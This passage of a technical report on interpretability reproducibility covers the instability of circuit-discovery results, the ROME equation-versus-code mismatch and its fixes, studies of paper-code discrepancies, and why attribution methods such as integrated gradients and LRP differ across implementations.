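Fixing the metric reduces disagreement most, but well over half the pairs still disagree. Circuit size mattered more than any of the seven choices, though it results from them and is not itself a setting in the grid. When Mahale removed the size class from the statement, the flip rate fell to 57.3 per cent. When he also compared only circuits of the same size, it fell to 27.1 per cent, still above the 20 per cent threshold for instability he had set in advance.

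That last figure averages over two very different ranges. With the size class kept in the statement, the same-size flip rate was between 34 and 58 per cent at every size from 10 to 2,000 edges, and zero at 5,000 and 10,000. The zeros are little evidence that the explanation is stable, because random sets of that many edges touch every component in the model and so also yield only one statement.

### Why size and statement have different drivers

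The metric had the most influence on the statement but almost none on the circuit's structure, which Mahale measured as the logarithm of the number of edges. The metric accounted for 0.7 per cent of the variation in that measure, while the interaction between ablation and corruption accounted for 78.8 per cent. A standards body that looked only at this analysis would fix the ablation, which leaves a flip rate of 70.1 per cent.

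The two rankings can differ because the size analysis ignores where a circuit lies, while the statement reduces size to three classes. In the size analysis, two 10-edge circuits count as identical even if one is in the early layers and the other in the late ones. A circuit can also double from 5,000 to 10,000 edges without changing the statement. Neither analysis shows which choice most affects the particular edges that a search selects.

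The discarded combinations also affect how important the metric appears. The threshold rule discarded only 0.3 per cent of combinations under comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much the output suffers when the selected parts are removed, but between 63 and 78 per cent under the other three metrics. As a result, comprehensiveness supplied 52 per cent of the results instead of the intended quarter. The imbalance is greater in the flip rate because it counts pairs, and about 77 per cent of the pairs that share a metric use comprehensiveness. The flip rate of 59.4 per cent for a fixed metric therefore mainly reflects comprehensiveness.

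### How much weight the 73 per cent can bear

The discovered circuits are not arbitrary. Mahale ran random circuits of matching sizes through the same program. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones flipped on 27.5 per cent of pairs and the random ones on 42.3 per cent. Over all sizes together, the random circuits look more stable than the discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7 per cent, because the large random circuits can yield only one statement.

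Mahale devised the rule that generates the statements, and another author would have devised a different one. He tested ten alternatives. Nine changed the boundaries between size classes and gave flip rates from 70 to 77 per cent, while the tenth dropped size altogether. The simplest statement in the study, written for a person affected by a decision and with only two possible values, still flipped on 39.5 per cent of pairs. The exact flip rate depends on the rule, but none of the versions he tried came close to agreement.

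A more serious reservation is that Mahale did not restrict the grid to options that answer the same question. He reasonably took published use as proof that an option was defensible, but some of the 73.2 per cent must come from comparing answers to different questions. The flip rate therefore overstates how unstable any single, well-defined finding would be. The problem with the filings remains, because a regulator who reads "early layers" cannot tell which question the analyst asked.

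The measured flip rate is not necessarily a lower bound, although Mahale calls it one because the library lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. The rate is an average over pairs, so adding an option that usually led to the most common statement would lower it.

These results all come from one task in one small model. Mahale pre-registered a smaller grid for Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

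### Scoring edges with EAP-IG

Part of the variation may begin with how the search scores edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them, and an exact test of each requires its own run of the model. Mahale's searches used gradient-based approximations, chiefly from a family called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, EAP estimates how much the loss $L$ (a measure of how badly the model does on the task) would rise if the edge carried its corrupted value:

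$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the input to $v$ changes. EAP multiplies this gradient by the difference between the two outputs, which gives a linear estimate of the change in loss from its value on the clean prompt.

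Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that this fails where the loss is flat at the clean prompt but rises further away. Their alternative, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

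In the sum, $z$ and $z'$ are the vectors that represent the tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\partial z_v$ refers to the input of $v$. An invented example replaces all these vectors with a single number. The clean value is 2, the corrupted value is 0, and the loss is the larger of zero and 1 minus the value. Corruption therefore raises the loss from 0 to 1. The slope is zero at the clean value, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. With $m = 5$, EAP-IG takes the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is −1 at the first two points and zero at the rest, so the average is −0.4. Multiplying this by the change from clean to corrupted, −2, gives a score of 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1.

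The program scores each edge, averages the scores over the prompts, keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, and deletes any that lead nowhere. Hanna and colleagues used five blends and selected the final edges with a greedy search. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

### How stable the scores are

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it would vary with another sample. They first measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. An edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. Because the measurements were exact, this variation reflects real differences in how much the edge matters on each prompt. With EAP, which approximates these effects, the standard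 deviation often exceeded the average.

They then reran the whole EAP-IG search on 100 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing prompts at random from the original set with replacement. Pairs of circuits from these samples had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks, but the overlap varied widely. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.67 on IOI, while every sample gave the same circuit on subject-verb agreement. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters, it was 0.33 on a task about year ranges. The average overlap was higher with newly generated prompts (0.79) and paraphrases (0.80).

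Changing the settings had larger effects. On the year-range task in the Llama model, one version of EAP-IG summed scores across prompts and ablated with mean values. Another took the median score and ablated with values from corrupted prompts. The two circuits overlapped by only 0.086, but their outputs differed from the full model's on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts, so there is almost no reason to prefer either on this measure.

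When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on the year-range task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits. The most common edge appeared in 91.5 per cent of them, but few others came close. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8, a threshold their IOI circuits in GPT-2 small would not meet.

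### Several explanations that all fit

A network might have more than one correct circuit, even if it is measured perfectly. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to circuits by training a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

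Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error. On average, each circuit's activations were consistent with about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Most of these explanations were incompatible, because they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons.

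As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but no network in the size experiment had only one interpretation. These are toy networks, and the result may not carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who expects larger models to have a single interpretation needs to show why.

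In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in language models that complicates Mahale's conclusion. They ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models and varied how common the words in the prompts were. Repeated searches with equally common words found circuits that overlapped by 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model. Yet the circuits worked on one another's prompts, and in the four larger models the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of a circuit's performance. If searches merely pick different circuits from an interchangeable set, low overlap is weak evidence that the mechanism differs.

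Mahale answers this objection by comparing which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. He concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because his smallest circuits were right about 51 per cent of the time, which is close to the rate for guessing between two names, and guesses agree only by chance whatever produces them. His largest circuits were right 95 per cent of the time and agreed on 92 per cent of prompts, so their low kappa depends on a few errors.

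The search method may explain some of this. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues report that ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy in models larger than Pythia-160m, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2 to 15 per cent. Many of Mahale's small circuits may not work. That would be a good reason not to file them, but it is a different problem from having several working explanations.

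### What better documentation would cure

In Mahale's grid, each full combination of settings leads to one circuit and one statement, so a second team that knew every setting, including the seed, should arrive at the same statement. Complete documentation would therefore remove the entire 73.2 per cent as a source of disagreement between teams that intend to follow the same method. The finding would still depend just as much on the method. A team could perfectly document "mean ablation, logit difference, strictest threshold" and still have a conclusion that changes under another defensible metric, which it could discover only by running the alternatives.

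Sampling is similar. If the first team publishes its prompts, the second can recover the same circuit, including whatever is specific to those prompts. Using more prompts would make the average scores steadier, and exact tests would remove the noise that EAP adds. But an edge would still matter more on some prompts than on others, so a single circuit may describe an average that fits few prompts well.

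Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data and flawless records. Méloux and colleagues note that the instability they measured is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, since some of the variation could be noise. When several explanations do fit equally well, researchers can at least state the assumptions they used to choose one. Simplicity is an obvious criterion, but it was not enough to single out one explanation in the toy networks. Any of the explanations might serve a researcher who only needs to predict or control the model, but an auditor who has to say where in the model a decision came from cannot treat them as interchangeable.

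## What happens when the code computes something other than the published equation?

Complete documentation helps a second team only if the code matches it. In 2024 two research groups independently found that the released code for ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a popular method for changing one fact in a language model, computed something slightly different from the equation in the ROME paper, which was sound. The difference hardly mattered for most facts, but for a few it destroyed the model.

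### How ROME changes a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built ROME to test whether models store facts in the MLPs of their middle layers. Causal tracing had pointed to those MLPs, specifically at the last token of the subject's name. If one of them holds a fact, rewriting its weights should change what the model says about the subject. In one example, the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

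An MLP has two weight matrices. The first one, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector, which ROME treats as a key. The second matrix, $W$, multiplies the key to give the MLP's output, which ROME treats as the value stored under that key. On this view $W$ works like a lookup table, with $Wk \approx v$ for every stored pair of key and value. An edit adds one new pair in three steps:

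1. Find the key for the subject. A key depends on the words before the subject as well as on the subject itself, so ROME puts several short random texts in front of "Space Needle", records the key each time, and takes the average, $\bar{k}$.
2. Find the value for the new fact. ROME searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same sort of thing.
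3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $\bar{k}$ while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W\bar{k})\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top\,\bar{k}}$$

The term $v_* - W\bar{k}$ is the gap between the value the edit requires and the value the matrix currently returns. $C$ is the (uncentred) covariance matrix of the keys, which measures how strongly keys vary in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from directions that many other keys use. The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, so every row of the resulting matrix is a multiple of the same vector. Such a matrix has rank one, hence the method's name. The denominator is a single number that sets the size of the change.

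### The equation beside the code

Here is the published change to $W$, followed by the one that the released code made:

$$\Delta_{\text{paper}} = \frac{(v_* - W\bar{k})\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top\,\bar{k}} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - W\,\boldsymbol{k^u})\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top\,\boldsymbol{k^u}}$$

The bold $k^u$ is the unprefixed key, computed from the prompt with no random text in front. It replaces the averaged key in two of the four positions. The slip is easy to miss because the code splits the work between two functions. One function averages the prefixed keys and multiplies by $C^{-1}$. The other computes everything else, using the unprefixed key.

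Both versions map a key exactly to the target value, but they use different keys. The published version gives $\hat{W}\bar{k} = v_*$, as intended, while the code gives $\hat{W}k^u = v_*$. Anyone who had multiplied the code's edited matrix by the averaged key $\bar{k}$ would have seen that the result differed from $v_*$.

The substitution in the divisor is the dangerous one. When the same key appears on both sides of $C^{-1}$, the divisor is a weighted sum of squares, so it is always positive and gets close to zero only if the key does. With two different keys, the divisor can be close to zero however large the keys are, which makes the change very large. In an invented example, keys have two numbers and values have one. Let $W = (1, 1)$, $\bar{k} = (2, 0)$ and $v_* = 5$, and let $C$ be the identity matrix, so that it drops out.

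| | Published equation | Code, $k^u = (1.9, 0.3)$ | Code, $k^u = (0.02, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor | 4 | 3.8 | 0.04 |
| Change to $W$ | (1.5, 0) | (1.47, 0) | (149, 0) |
| New output for an unrelated key (1, 1), previously 2 | 3.5 | 3.47 | 151 |

The code does nearly what the paper describes as long as the plain key is similar to the averaged key. When the two keys point in very different directions, the edit still writes its fact but also overwrites much of the other information stored in the matrix.

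### How the mismatch came to light

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made long series of edits to the same model and found that a single ROME edit could suddenly leave it useless. They called these "disabling edits". To check whether damage had built up from earlier edits, they applied each disabling edit to an unedited model, and it still broke. Disabling edits also moved the edited layer about a thousand times as far from its original weights as other edits did. They correctly ruled out accumulated damage, but wrongly concluded that disabling edits were "a fundamental limitation of ROME".

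Two members of that team returned to the problem with a new colleague in *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024). They made 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using false statements from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues had compiled to test editing. For each edit they recorded the size of the change to $W$ and how varied the model's text was afterwards, because a broken model tends to repeat a single word. Some edits formed a separate cluster with very large changes to $W$. The team looked in the method's mathematics for a reason the changes should be so large, found none, and only then compared the equation with the code.

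They wrote two corrected versions. r-ROME uses the averaged key in all four positions, as the paper specifies. p-ROME uses the plain key in all four, which departs from the paper but is at least consistent. The scores below combine three measures: how often the edited model prefers the new fact to the old one, how often it still does so when the prompt is paraphrased, and how often it leaves related facts alone. (The combination is a harmonic mean, which a single low measure pulls down sharply.)

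| Test | Original code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 5,000 separate edits | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |
| GPT-2 XL, 5,000 separate edits | 89.35 | 89.18 | 87.15 |
| GPT-J, 5,000 edits in sequence | 57.53 | 80.20 | 75.64 |

The error barely affects scores when each edit is made separately. r-ROME scores three points higher than the original code on GPT-J and a fraction of a point lower on GPT-2 XL. Rerunning the original code would not have revealed the error, because Gupta and colleagues got almost the same score with it on GPT-2 XL as the 89.2 reported in the original paper. The error shows up when edits accumulate in one model, because one disabling edit ruins everything after it. In that setting, the model edited with the original code preferred the new fact only 62 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent that a model with no preference would score.

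The ROME paper's appendix reports a trial without prefixes that may have been close to p-ROME. It scored 86.1, against 89.2 for the original method. If the trial took every key from the plain prompt, the averaged key and the plain key were identical and the mismatch disappeared. But the trial measured separate edits, on which a consistent plain key does slightly worse, so the result favored keeping the prefixes and did not reveal the problem in the code. The appendix also specifies 20 prefixes, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10, while the main text specifies 50 of 2 to 10 tokens. That inconsistency seems harmless, since the other prefixed variants tested scored within 0.1 of the original.

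### Why only some facts broke the model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found the same mismatch in a different way. They compared facts already known to make a model collapse with 1,000 ordinary ones, examining the fraction's numerator and denominator separately. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the collapse cases and 9.60 for the ordinary ones, while the numerators differed by only a factor of about two.

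Their corrected version, C-ROME, makes the same repair as r-ROME. They measured the damage with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. The table gives the highest perplexity they saw after a single edit on each model's collapse cases.

| Model | Before editing | Original code | C-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.77 | 26,084.66 | 70.71 |
| GPT-J | 49.04 | 25,909.24 | 51.77 |
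| Llama2-7b | 33.18 | 10,574.76 | 33.20 |

On ordinary facts the original code did little harm. Its worst result on GPT-2 XL was 74.32.

Yang and colleagues found that nearly all the collapse cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token in these models can draw information only from itself, and its key is quite unlike the keys of later tokens. Adding a prefix moves the subject away from the start, so the averaged key looks normal while the plain key does not. When the researchers put random text in front of the collapse prompts, the plain keys looked normal too. They suspect that the first token's isolation causes the difference, partly because the first token showed no such difference in the encoder of T5-3B, where tokens can also draw on later ones. The position information that models add to each token explains only part of the difference.

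Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b did not collapse on these facts, because their software automatically inserts a special marker before the text, so the subject is never first. All three collapsed once the researchers removed the marker. A team testing the original code on these newer models would have found that ROME handled the troublesome facts well, and could have blamed the earlier failures on the older models. Llama2-7b also collapsed on 21 other records of the 21,919 in CounterFact. The subjects in those records end in a full stop, and Yang and colleagues do not explain why the model collapsed on them.

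### What the repair cost

C-ROME kept the models intact but often failed to write the new fact. In the collapse cases, the edit succeeded for 5 per cent of facts in GPT-2 XL, 31 per cent in GPT-J and 19 per cent in Llama2-7b, compared with more than 90 per cent for ordinary facts. It often failed because the corrected edit stores the new value under the averaged key, while the test uses the plain prompt, whose key is far from the averaged one in exactly these cases. The original code stored the value under the plain key, so it could pass the test while ruining the model.

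As a remedy, Yang and colleagues also put one of the random prefixes before the prompt at test time. Success then rises to 100 per cent in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91 per cent in Llama2-7b. Success on paraphrased prompts remains low, at 17 to 33 per cent, compared with 42 to 50 per cent for ordinary facts. Users of the edited model must also know which prompts need a prefix.

The affected facts are rare, so these failures barely affect the averages in *Rebuilding ROME*, where r-ROME's edits to GPT-J succeed 99.7 per cent of the time. The published equation was therefore safer than the code, but it assumes that an average over prefixed prompts represents the subject in any context, which is false when the subject comes first in the prompt.

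### Which conclusions about ROME survive

In the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, the collapses disappeared when the code followed the equation, so the claim that disabling edits are a fundamental limitation of ROME does not hold for those models. The earlier paper had also suggested that such edits could be a source of adversarial attacks. That danger comes from the original code, not the method, and remains for anyone who still runs that code. Comparisons that judge ROME by long series of edits should also be read with caution if they used the original code.

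Edits still cause gradual damage with r-ROME, the corrected version. In GPT-J, the share of related facts left unchanged fell from 81 per cent for separate edits to 60 per cent after 5,000 sequential edits. Gupta and colleagues describe this decline as an inherent limitation.

ROME was originally meant to support a claim about where models store facts, and the mismatch doesn't affect most of the evidence for that claim. Causal tracing doesn't use the update equation, so its results depend on other things, such as the choice of noise, which Zhang and Nanda found inflates the peak in the middle layers. Ordinary single edits still work after the correction. The link between the edits and the tracing results is less certain. The original paper repeated its edits at many layers and token positions, and took the success of edits at middle layers as confirmation of the tracing results. Neither correction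 paper repeats that comparison. The pattern will probably hold, since so few facts trigger a collapse, but confirming it would require rerunning the comparison with consistent keys.

The mismatch also spread with the code, and each copy keeps the error until someone updates it, even after a correction is published. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers use ROME in work on interpretability and on making models forget information. After finding the error, Akshat Gupta asked the maintainers of EasyEdit, a library of editing methods, to adopt the correction. In the thread, *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, the maintainers agreed to add r-ROME but postponed the work because of a conference deadline.

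### How common are such mismatches?

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects paper-code discrepancies that people have already reported. It defines a discrepancy as a meaningful conflict between a publication's method and its implementation, such that the code does not faithfully reproduce the method. There are three types: the code does something different from the paper, the code contains an important step that the paper omits, or the paper describes a step that the code lacks. The definition excludes bugs unrelated to the paper's description, default settings that a user can change to match the paper, and routine engineering details. ROME's mismatch would be the first type, because the code contradicts an equation. The second type is broader than the usual meaning of "discrepancy" in this report, since it includes choices the paper doesn't mention.

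They searched 10,636 user-reported issues from 1,890 code repositories, along with 171 reports by teams that had tried to reproduce a paper. Automatic filtering and manual checks left 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers. Just over half were classed as differences, and the most commonly affected parts were the algorithm and the training loss. They added 543 synthetic cases by having GPT-5 alter working code from 204 other projects.

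These numbers can't be turned into a rate. A discrepancy enters the real set only if somebody noticed it and described it clearly enough for others to verify, so the reported ones may be a small part of the total. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked additional discrepancies that three language models had flagged in 20 papers from the dataset. Including those already on record, they counted 129, or more than six per paper. But every paper in the dataset already had at least one discrepancy, so this sample cannot represent papers in general.

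The dataset's main use is to test whether language models can find discrepancies when given a paper and its code. The best of 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7 per cent of the real discrepancies. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better than this early 2026 figure. The models mostly erred by missing discrepancies. In the check on 20 papers, 95 per cent of what Gemini 2.5 Pro reported was correct, but it found only 41 per cent of the pooled discrepancies. Steps missing from the paper were the hardest to detect, because a model has no statement to compare the code with and must judge whether an unexplained line matters.

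A second approach is to search a sample of papers for unreported discrepancies. For *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026; a different Wang and Meng from those behind the IOI and ROME papers) randomly drew 50 spotlight papers with code and experiments from ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. They kept the 36 whose materials, computing needs and models were manageable. AI agents then compared the papers with their code, without running it, and recorded 238 cases where the code contradicted an explicit statement in the paper. In one paper, the stated learning rate was a tenth of the rate in the code. In another case, the code squared a distance that the paper described as unsquared, which changes what is rewarded during training.

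The contradictions affected 669 of the 1,029 published measurements in the study. There are more affected measurements than contradictions because one altered loss function can affect every number in a table. The agents rated 73 of the contradictions as highly severe, and 25 of the 36 papers had at least one of these.

*ReproBridge* warns that the counts are not "human-validated error rates". Agents both found the contradictions and judged their severity, and nobody reran the experiments both ways to measure the effect on the results. The 1,029 measurements were those for which five people, following the paper wherever it conflicted with the code, had obtained results compatible with the published score. Many of the alleged contradictions may therefore make little difference to the numbers. But the study had already excluded 183 measurements that ran but did not match the published score,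 and the most damaging contradictions could be in those.

The study's main experiment tested the effect of documenting such problems. Four AI models tried to reproduce the measurements, either from the released code or from a package that added repaired code, a working software environment, scripts to launch each experiment, and a guide to every ambiguous choice and conflict. Average success was 76.4 per cent with the released code and 92.6 per cent with the package. In a smaller test with one model and 12 papers, removing the guide reduced success from 93.0 to 89.2 per cent, while restoring the original code but keeping the rest of the package reduced it to 87.8 per cent. However, a wrong decision in the package can be passed on to later users.

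Some discrepancies probably begin when authors decide what readers need to know. In *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied bioinformatics software and found that the most common cause of inconsistency was detail that the authors considered non-essential. Authors could easily think the same about whether a key comes from a prefixed or an unprefixed prompt.

Neither SciCoQA nor *ReproBridge* measures interpretability papers specifically. A few of the 36 ICML papers in *ReproBridge* concern interpretable models, but it doesn't count them separately, and SciCoQA's real cases come from across computer science, mostly AI. Documented cases in interpretability include ROME and errors in the training code and metrics of sparse autoencoders. These cases show that mismatches occur and can change conclusions, but estimating a rate would also require counting the papers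 that someone checked and found consistent.

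## Why can two implementations of one attribution method disagree?

ROME's error spread because people copied one program. By contrast, programmers have written most attribution methods, such as saliency maps, several times for different libraries and languages. Two programs can both follow the published method and still give the same pixel different scores. This is less likely when an equation defines the method than when the method is a set of rules for handling each kind of layer.

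### An attribution method with an exact formula

Integrated gradients compares an input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, an input chosen to represent the absence of any signal, such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the score of feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

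where $F$ is the network's output. The integral follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ along the way. The formula then multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the method from axioms, because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. Three of the axioms matter most here:

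- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the network's outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however differently their designers built them.
- **Completeness.** The scores must add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Integrated gradients satisfies all three. It is implementation-invariant because it uses only the gradients of the overall function, which do not depend on how the network's layers compute that function.

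The 2017 paper also presented integrated gradients as the only method of its kind that gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) offers new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. But even when the formula is unique, the user still has to choose a baseline and a way to compute the integral.

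### One equation, several answers

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature network to show why plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a plain gradient gives the feature a score of 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from a baseline of 0 to $x = 2$. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the exact score, 1.

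A program cannot measure the slope at every point, so it samples a few and adds them up. With five steps, the result depends on where in each step it takes the sample:

| Sampling rule | Values of $x$ sampled | Slopes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end of each step | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.2 |
| Right end | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4, 1.8 | 1, 1, ?, 0, 0 | 0.8 or 1.2 |

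The middle rule samples the corner at $x = 1$, where the slope is undefined. The software has to assign the slope a value there, and the score is 0.8 if that value is 0 and 1.2 if it is 1.

The approximation printed in the 2017 paper samples the right end of each step. (EAP-IG, an edge-scoring method that uses the same integral, does too, so its worked example gave 0.8 instead of 1.) Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 per cent, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. In the example, if the slope at the corner is counted as zero, a right-hand sum gives 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.993 with 300.

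"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also recommends checking that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, as completeness requires. This check catches a sum with too few steps, such as one that gives 0.8 when the outputs differ by 1. It does not detect a different baseline. With a baseline of 1, the output is the same at the baseline and at the input, so the exact score is 0 and passes the check. The scores of 1 and 0 are both correct because they explain different changes in the input, from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 2, so using more steps will not make them agree.

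For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black baseline but acknowledge that random noise also contains no object. In *Captum* (2020), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues describe a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. They list black, white and the average of the two as common baselines and leave the choice to the user.

### Methods that depend on how the network is written

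Two older methods work backwards through the network one layer at a time. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the input. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, give the simplest rule for the amount that unit $j$ passes down to unit $i$:

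$$r_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_j = b_j + \sum_k x_k w_{kj}$$

$R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ received, $x_i$ is the value of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units. The total $z_j$ includes the bias $b_j$, a constant that unit $j$ adds whatever its input. Each lower unit therefore receives a share of $R_j$ proportional to its contribution to $z_j$, and the bias absorbs some of $R_j$ too.

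DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and a baseline and records how much each unit changes. Its Rescale rule divides the change in a nonlinear unit's output by the change in that unit's input, and uses this ratio in place of the slope used in an ordinary gradient calculation. Because the ratio is calculated over the whole change from baseline to input, it can be nonzero even when the slope at the input is zero.

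Multiplying slopes layer by layer gives the slope of the whole function, however a programmer has divided the function into layers. Ratios over large jumps lack this property in general, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed with two small networks:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

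The networks subtract the 1 at different stages. This changes their internal values only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then both output zero, so they compute the same function. At the input (3, 1) both output 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both output 0. Working through the methods by hand gives these scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
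| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, bias counted in $z_j$ | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP, bias left out of $z_j$ | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

In network A, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT's ratio of output change to input change is ½. Since $x_1$ changes by 3, its score is 1.5. In network B, the outer ratio is 1, but the inner unit that subtracts the 1 has a ratio of ⅔, so the score for $x_1$ is 2.

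Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives the two networks different scores, but on this example that is true only if the divisor leaves out the bias. Koenen and Wright's version of the rule includes the bias and gives identical scores, because in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, it is equivalent to multiplying each feature by its gradient. Someone testing whether "LRP" satisfies implementation invariance could therefore reach either conclusion from the same two networks, depending on whether the divisor includes the bias.

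### Several rules under one name

Most users of LRP choose from a family of rules. The α-β rule treats contributions that raise a unit's total separately from those that lower it:

$$r_{i \leftarrow j} = \alpha R_j\,\frac{\max(c_{ij}, 0)}{P_j} + \beta R_j\,\frac{\min(c_{ij}, 0)}{N_j}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ (its value times the weight), and $P_j$ and $N_j$ are the totals of the positive and negative contributions to unit $j$, biases included. Koenen and Wright's library, innsight, sets α to 0.5 by default. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used another library, Zennit, with its defaults of α = 2 and β = −1.

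The difference between two implementations can reverse the sign of an attribution score. Suppose a unit has two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights of 3 and −1 and no bias, so its output is 2.

| Rule | Input that adds 3 | Input that subtracts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 3 | −1 |
| α-β rule, α = 2 | 4 | −2 |
| α-β rule, α = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 2, so checking the total would not distinguish them. In the last row, the input that lowered the output gets the same positive score as the input that raised it. A paper that reports "the α-β rule with default settings" is ambiguous unless it also names the library.

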